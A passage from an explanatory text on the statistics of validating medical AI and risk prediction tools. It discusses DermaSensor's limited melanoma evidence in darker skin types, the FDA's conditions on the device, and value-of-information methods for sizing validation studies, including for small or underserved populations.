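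$$(1-m)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m* when *m* is small. After 30 cases without a miss, the miss rate is probably below 3/30, or 10%. The exact formula gives 29 cases, since 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. The Pilbara retinal calculation gave 35 because it used a two-sided interval, which is stricter.

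The rule of three helps in interpreting claims of 100% sensitivity. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested DermaSensor on 150 lesions that patients had noticed themselves. The device flagged all 22 cancers, along with nearly all the other lesions, and the rule gives an upper limit of about 14% for its miss rate. Only three of the cancers were melanomas. For three cases the rule gives a useless limit of 100%, while the exact formula gives 63%, so the device's sensitivity for melanoma could be as low as 37%.

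In the main study, 276 people with skin types IV to VI had twelve melanomas, or one for every 23 people. At that rate, finding 29 melanomas would take about 670 such participants. If the device misses any, the study has to be larger.

| Melanomas missed | Melanomas needed to show sensitivity above 90% | Participants of types IV to VI | Chance that a device with 95% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
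| 0 | 29 | 670 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 1,060 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 1,400 | 41% |

The last column shows why 29 is a minimum and a poor target. A device that really catches 95% of melanomas would probably miss at least one of the 29 and fail the test. By the formula from the Perth retinal study, such a device needs 183 melanomas, or about 4,200 participants, to have an 80% chance of passing.

The Perth team used stored photographs, but researchers can't fill this gap from an archive because DermaSensor has to scan a lesion while it is still on the patient. They can instead recruit where melanomas are more common. In *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study*, Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues (2023) scanned 440 lesions that dermatologists at ten centres suspected were melanoma, and the device caught 96% of the melanomas. But specialists and primary care doctors see different patients,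 so sensitivity in one setting may not carry over to the other.

### What the other cancers can tell

The overall sensitivity of 95.5% is weak evidence of how well the device detects melanoma in darker skin, because 176 of the 224 high-risk lesions were basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas. If the device had missed all twelve melanomas in types IV to VI, its overall sensitivity would still have been 204 out of 224, or 91%, well above the doctors' 83%.

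The device was also weaker at detecting melanoma in general, which the overall figure doesn't show. It caught 98% of the carcinomas but only 42 of the 48 melanomas and severely atypical moles (87.5%). Of the 29 melanomas alone, it caught 24 (83%).

The manufacturer, DermaSensor (2023), reported 48 skin cancers in types IV to VI and described the device's performance as similar across skin types, with an AUC of 0.764 in types IV to VI and 0.779 in types I to III. DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) gives a sensitivity of 92.2% in types IV to VI (interval 82.1% to 96.8%) and 96.5% in types I to III (92.1% to 98.5%). These percentages match 47 of 51 high-risk lesions in types IV to VI and 167 of 173 in types I to III, which add up to the study's 214 of 224. The 51 probably include three severely atypical moles that the count of 48 cancers leaves out.

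Excluding the twelve melanomas, there were 39 carcinomas in skin types IV to VI, and the device caught 37 of them (interval for the detection rate: 83% to 99%). This is reasonable evidence that the device can detect the two common cancers in these skin types, but it doesn't show whether the device can detect melanoma in them.

"Similar" is also generous. The device missed 3.5% of high-risk lesions in types I to III and 7.8% in types IV to VI. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a sensitivity up to 12 points lower in types IV to VI. The company says that its method is unaffected by melanin, the pigment that darkens skin. The study only weakly supports that claim, because it could easily have failed to detect a 12-point loss.

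An analyst could use partial pooling to combine the ten out of twelve with the 32 of 36 melanomas that the device caught in types I to III. The interval would be narrower, but only because the analyst had assumed that skin type makes little difference, which is the point in doubt.

### What the FDA required

The FDA accepted that the evidence was limited and attached two conditions. The label states that there are fewer data on the device's sensitivity for melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and that the decision to refer these patients for suspicious pigmented lesions "should be primarily based on clinical concern". The FDA (2024) also announced that the manufacturer must test the device further after it goes on sale, including in groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies.

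A doctor can follow the label by using the device to add referrals but never to cancel them. The patient goes to a dermatologist if either the doctor is worried or the device flags the lesion. In the main study, this rule would have caught at least ten of the twelve melanomas, and possibly all of them. It would also prevent doctors from withdrawing referrals after seeing the device's result, as happened with the two type IV melanomas. But at least 74% of these patients' benign lesions would lead to a referral.

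In November 2025, 22 months after the authorisation, DermaSensor's compendium still carried the same precaution, and the only skin-type analysis it summarised was from the main study. This doesn't show how far the required testing has got, since the compendium is a company brochure and need not mention a study still enrolling patients.

The FDA has since set out a timetable for studies of this kind. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order in force since April 2026, moves melanoma devices for dermatologists from class III, where each device needs its own full approval, to class II, where a manufacturer can show that a new device is equivalent to an earlier one and meets a set of special requirements. The two existing devices are MelaFind, which is no longer on sale, and Nevisense. DermaSensor was already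 in class II under a separate regulation, so the order does not change its obligations.

Under the order, the FDA expects to agree on a study plan within 90 days of clearing a device. The manufacturer should then enrol half the participants within 24 months and all within 36. On that timetable, a study required in January 2024 would finish enrolling in about April 2027.

The order also requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. One commenter asked the FDA to require that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 90%. The FDA set no minimum for the lower end, but it requires manufacturers to give confidence intervals on the label. If the observed sensitivity is enough, a device that detected nine of ten melanomas would pass, although the exact confidence interval for that result starts at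 55%.

Manufacturers must report results by skin type, but the rule sets no minimum for each type. A device that caught 98 of 100 melanomas in lighter skin and two of eight in darker skin would have an overall sensitivity of 93%. A doctor would have to read the breakdown on the label to see the problem.

Most members of the FDA's advisory panel said in 2022 that the agency needed more information about how these devices perform in real use. The FDA replied that it had enough to write the rules and that studies done after the devices go on sale could supply more data on groups with few cases.

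### Selling it now or waiting

The best argument for authorising DermaSensor is that doctors without it missed a third of the melanomas in skin types IV to VI, and the best single guess is that the device misses fewer. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, add that more than a third of US patients have trouble getting dermatology care, and that the average wait for an appointment is 35 days.

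Waiting for certainty could also take decades. The main study ran from 2020 to 2022 and enrolled 276 people with skin types IV to VI. At that pace, enrolling 670 would take about five years and enrolling 4,200 about thirty. The FDA could have limited the authorisation to types I to III, but doctors would have had no device for their other patients, and the manufacturer would have had less reason to study them.

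But the device may do less good than its sensitivity suggests. In a study of 108 primary care doctors, seeing its result raised their sensitivity from 82% to 91% and lowered their specificity from 44% to 32%. If the same changes occurred where 14% of suspicious lesions are high-risk, as in the main study, doctors would make about eight more needless referrals for each additional high-risk lesion they referred. Those patients would join the same queue for a dermatologist. Venkatesh and colleagues note that low specificity helped to end sales of MelaFind, and that only about 5% of the doctors in DermaSensor's main study worked in rural areas, where patients wait longest.

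They welcome the FDA's demand for more testing in underrepresented groups, but think this evidence should ideally come before a device goes on sale. A manufacturer that is already selling its product has less reason to hurry, and could lose customers if the results are unfavourable. The authorisation also sets a precedent, because later devices can reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to DermaSensor, and their evidence could have the same gap.

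Authorising the device for these patients seems defensible as long as doctors use it only to add referrals. The evidence is too weak to let a "Monitor" result overrule a doctor who is worried about a mole on darker skin. The FDA could improve its requirement for a new study by publishing the number of melanomas the study must include and the result that would count as a failure. It could do this without a formal analysis weighing the harm of waiting against the value of more data. If the study found 29 melanomas and the device missed one, its observed sensitivity would be 97%, but the data could not rule out a true sensitivity of 85%. The FDA should decide before the results arrive whether that would be good enough to remove the caution from the label.

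## A heart attack model: use it now or collect more data first

The FDA made two separate decisions about DermaSensor at the same time: it let the device go on sale and ordered more research on it. Whether to use a model depends on which option looks best today, and whether to study it further depends on how much harm a wrong choice could do. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calculates that harm for a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Health economists already use this kind of analysis to judge whether research is worth its price.

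### Treat no one, everyone, or the people the model flags

The data come from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to its 17,796 patients outside the United States, using age, pulse, blood pressure and details of the heart attack to predict death within 30 days. They wanted to know whether the model would be useful for Americans. They pretended to have data on only 500 of the trial's 23,034 American patients, chosen at random, of whom 43 died. The researchers set the risk threshold for more aggressive treatment at 2%, so one missed death counts as much as 49 needless treatments.

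Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone covers the 43 patients who died and the 457 who survived. The model would leave 149 patients untreated, and *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) reports that 147 of them survived and two died. Sparing 147 survivors treatment counts as much as treating three patients who died. Since the model misses two, it beats treating everyone by the equivalent of one death in 500 patients, a difference in net benefit of 0.002. The model's AUC of 0.85 doesn't show how small this lead is. One more death among the 149 would have erased it.

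The model's lead over treating everyone has a 95% interval of −0.0050 to 0.0055, so it is not significant by the usual test. Sadatsafavi and colleagues would use the model anyway, because the next patient needs a decision and the model has the highest expected net benefit. They make an exception where switching has large costs that a hospital can't recover. Using the model would also make it harder to check later, as happens with sepsis alerts.

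### What the uncertainty costs

Suppose a clinic's software has a net benefit of +0.010 with probability 0.6 and −0.005 with probability 0.4, compared with 0 for treating no one. Using it is worth 0.6 × 0.010 − 0.4 × 0.005, or 0.004 on average, so the clinic should use it. If the clinic could learn the truth first, it would use the software only when it helps, which is worth 0.6 × 0.010, or 0.006. The uncertainty therefore costs 0.002, or 20 true positives per 10,000 people. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

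$$\text{EVPI}=E\left[\max(0,\ NB_{\text{model}},\ NB_{\text{all}})\right]-\max\left(0,\ E[NB_{\text{model}}],\ E[NB_{\text{all}}]\right)$$

The first term is the average net benefit if we always knew the best option, and the second is the average net benefit of the option that looks best now.

For the heart attack model, the researchers drew 10,000 samples of 500 patients, with replacement, from the original 500, and treated each sample as what the population might look like.

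| Possible truth | Use the model | Treat everyone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0830 | 0.0801 | 0.0830 |
| 2 | 0.0936 | 0.1010 | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.0787 | 0.0784 | 0.0787 |
| Average of 10,000 | 0.0694 | 0.0674 | 0.0699 |

Using the model was best in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone was best in the other 24.1%. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.0699 − 0.0694, or 0.0005. Americans have about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so removing the uncertainty would be equivalent to gaining 400 true positives or avoiding 19,600 false positives a year. Gaining 400 true positives would save fewer than 400 lives, since treatment will not save everyone it reaches. The national figure also assumes that trial participants resemble everyone who has a heart attack.

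### More data, and a misleading zero

The EVPI generally falls as the sample grows. At the 2% threshold, it was zero with all 23,034 American patients. It fell much faster at 5% and 10%, where a few hundred patients were nearly enough to settle the choice.

The EVPI can also be zero just because the sample is small. About 13% of the 500 patients, or 65 people, had a predicted risk below 1%, and none of them died. Resampling these survivors never produces a death, so at a 1% threshold the model beats treating everyone in every resample, and more data seem worthless. Yet by the rule of three, 65 survivors and no deaths are compatible with a death rate of up to 4.6%. A clinic that tested software on 20 local patients and found no missed cases could be falsely reassured in the same way.

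The 2025 paper avoids this with a flat prior, which treats every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the data arrive. In effect, it adds one caught death and one missed death to the sample. With this prior, the EVPI at the 1% threshold is 0.00037.

With the same 500 patients, the flat prior raises the EVPI at the 2% threshold from 0.0005 to 0.00125, or about 1,000 true positives a year. The imaginary missed death cuts the model's lead over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. Uncertainty matters most when two options are nearly tied, because the better one is hardest to pick. An analyst with few events should therefore report the EVPI under more than one prior.

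### The value of a study of a given size

No real study gives perfect information. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from choosing again after a study of a particular size. In the example above, suppose a study gives the right answer 90% of the time. The clinic will use the software if it helps and the study shows this (probability 0.54), or if it does harm and the study misses this (0.04). The average net benefit is 0.54 × 0.010 − 0.04 × 0.005, or 0.0052, which is 0.0012 more than from using the software now.

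| How often the study is right | Net benefit after the study | Gain per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0040 | 0 true positives |
| 80% | 0.0044 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.0052 | 12 |
| 100% | 0.0060 | 20 |

The study that is right 70% of the time has no value because the clinic would use the software whatever the study found. Even after a bad result, the software would still be the better bet. In this case, a study has value only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

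For a real model, a computer draws a possible truth from the prior, simulates a study of the planned size, picks the option that looks best with the new data added, and records that option's net benefit under that truth. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that data from 1,000 more American patients would add an expected net benefit of 0.00101 per decision, equivalent to 806 true positives a year. That is about four-fifths of the value of perfect information, and sampling more than 4,000 patients would add little.

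### Sample sizes that aim for the right decision

The Perth retinal study had 80% power only if the system's sensitivity was 95%. If it were 92%, the study would succeed about 20% of the time. Assurance is the chance of success averaged over all the values that might be true, so a planner who thought these two sensitivities equally likely would have an assurance of 50%.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the British covid-19 model, as if London had not yet tested it. Interval-width rules required 1,056 patients, mostly to estimate the calibration slope. Requiring a 90% chance that every interval would be as narrow as planned raised the number to 1,181. But a 90% chance of correctly identifying the best option at a 20% risk threshold required only 306 patients.

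A study of 306 patients would leave an interval more than 0.5 wide around the calibration slope, so it could settle whether to use the model at that threshold but would provide little information about individual patients' risks. The researchers chose 522 patients because increasing the sample to 1,181 brought an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8%. Planners can also set a target for each subgroup, which matters because a study with 90% assurance overall may have very little assurance for a minority within it.

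### When few people would use the answer

The total value of a study is its value per decision multiplied by the number of decisions it will inform. Sadatsafavi and colleagues describe a rule for choosing the sample size *N* that maximises

$$M\times\text{EVSI}(N)-W\times N$$

where *M* is the number of future decisions and *W* is the effort of recruiting one more patient, measured in true positives. They include the rule for completeness and do not apply it in their case study.

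The rule works against small groups. Suppose the study that is right 90% of the time needs 100 patients, and recruiting them costs as much as one true positive is worth. For a population facing 10,000 decisions, the study gains 12 true positives, which easily justifies the cost. A community facing 500 decisions would gain only 0.6, so under the rule the study isn't worth running. The break-even point is about 830 decisions. In the heart attack case, a region with 60 heart attacks a year would gain one true positive every 17 years from the 1,000-patient study.

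A trial can still be worthwhile for a small population. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) shows that the best trial size grows with the square root of the population, so it shrinks much more slowly than the population does. In one of its examples, 100 patients can have either a standard treatment that works half the time or a new one whose effect is unknown. The best plan is to try the new treatment on nine people and use the results to choose for the other 91. For 10,000 patients, the same formula gives a trial of about 100, or 1% of the population instead of 9%.

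However, the only drawback in that example is that some trial patients get the worse treatment. Validation usually avoids this, because researchers can compare predictions with outcomes without changing anyone's care. But it has fixed costs, such as ethics approval, travel and staff, that are about the same for 60 patients as for 600. If those costs exceed the total value of the data, the best sample size is zero.

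### The objection from fairness

A rule that adds up true positives will always favour studying large groups. The groups missing from the development data are often small, and some also have worse health and less access to care. If researchers always follow the rule, the small groups will never be studied, even though the model's performance is most uncertain for them.

One answer is to count all the decisions the results would inform. A community that makes 100 decisions a year makes 1,000 over ten years, enough to pass the break-even point in the example. Decisions in similar communities that share the results count too. This only works if the communities are alike and the software stays the same long enough for the results to remain useful.

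If a community will not use software that nobody has tested on its members, the alternative to the study is using no software. Sadatsafavi and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the net benefit of current practice instead of the net benefit of the option that looks best now. The study in the example is then worth 0.0052 per decision instead of 0.0012, and it breaks even at about 190 decisions. Much of the 0.0052 comes from the software itself, so the argument holds only if the community would refuse the software untested.

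Analysts can also give more weight to benefits for disadvantaged people. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015) set out a way to weigh total health against unfair inequality in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. In a common version, a small health gain for someone in a group counts (average health ÷ the group's health)^ε times as much as the same gain for an average person, where ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* reports that the United States has no established value for ε and that earlier work suggests 0.5 to 3.0.

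If a group can expect 50 healthy years and the average person 70, the weight is between 1.2 and 2.7. At the highest weight, the break-even point falls from 830 decisions to about 300. Such weights can change the decision in a close case, but they can't make up for a population that is thousands of times smaller. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting*, the literature on research priorities does not settle how to trade total health against inequality. Participants in a workshop described in *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* strongly supported making the health of the worst-off an overriding value, which would give it much more priority than a weight of 2.7.

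The most convincing answer is to make some level of checking a condition of use. The analysis can then help to design the study, but it is no longer used to decide whether to do one. Drug regulators already work this way. Friede, Posch and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations*, quote European guidance that patients with rare diseases deserve medicines of the same quality, safety and efficacy as other patients. European regulators may still accept less conventional methods when the population is very small. American guidance sets no lower standard for rare-disease drugs either. The Canadian ruling on recidivism scores placed a similar duty on the prison service, whatever the number of prisoners.

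Someone still has to pay for the studies, and a seller that must fund one for every small community may stop selling to them, leaving them with no software and no evidence. Public money would avoid this. The panel in *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing* ranked support from funders for small studies of underrepresented populations as its top option for equity. Panellists worried that such studies would be too small to show much, and one suggested combining their data.

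### A prior for people nobody has studied

Every calculation here starts from a prior, which for a never-sampled group has to be based on evidence from outside the group. For London, Sadatsafavi and colleagues used the spread of results across the eight other British regions. Their prior put the AUC between 0.746 and 0.775, and the average error in predicted risk between 25 percentage points too high and 24 too low. They assumed that London was like a random draw from those regions, which would be much harder to justify for a remote community.

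If the new group differs from the others, they suggest shifting the prior to the local disease rate, or lowering the expected calibration slope if the model may have fitted chance patterns in its development data. An analyst can also discount outside evidence, for example by counting 500 patients from elsewhere as 50. Experts can supply a prior in the same form. A clinician who thinks about 30% of patients have the disease, and is as unsure as someone who has seen ten patients, is in effect reporting three cases in ten. For a childhood kidney disease trial, Friede and colleagues describe a method that accounts for differences in experts' experience and training.

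An overconfident prior can make a study look pointless. The next table varies the chance that the software in the earlier example helps.

| Chance that the software helps | Best choice now | Cost of uncertainty per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | use it | 2.5 true positives |
| 60% | use it | 20 |
| 33% | no difference | 33 |
| 10% | do not use it | 10 |

Someone who infers from the majority's results that the model has a 95% chance of working for this group will see little reason for a local study. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10% will see more reason, but still less than someone who is unsure. The first two would make opposite choices for the same patients, and neither has any data from the group. Their disagreement is a better argument for a study than either estimate alone.

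Sadatsafavi and colleagues also ask what should happen to the prior once the new data arrive. Their method discards it, although what was already known about how often covid-19 patients deteriorated carried as much information as data from about 280 patients. Keeping the prior would help a small community reach a firmer answer, but a prior based on other people would pull that answer towards those people's results, as partial pooling does.

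If nobody can defend a prior for whether the software works, a planner can choose a sample size without one. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) proposes a sample size that keeps the expected loss from a wrong choice below a set limit, ε, whatever the truth is. (This ε is unrelated to the one for inequality.) In the example, a clinic that follows a study that is right 80% of the time loses an average of 0.2 × 0.010, or 0.002, if the software helps, and 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.001, if it harms. If the clinic can tolerate an average loss of 0.002, that study is large enough.
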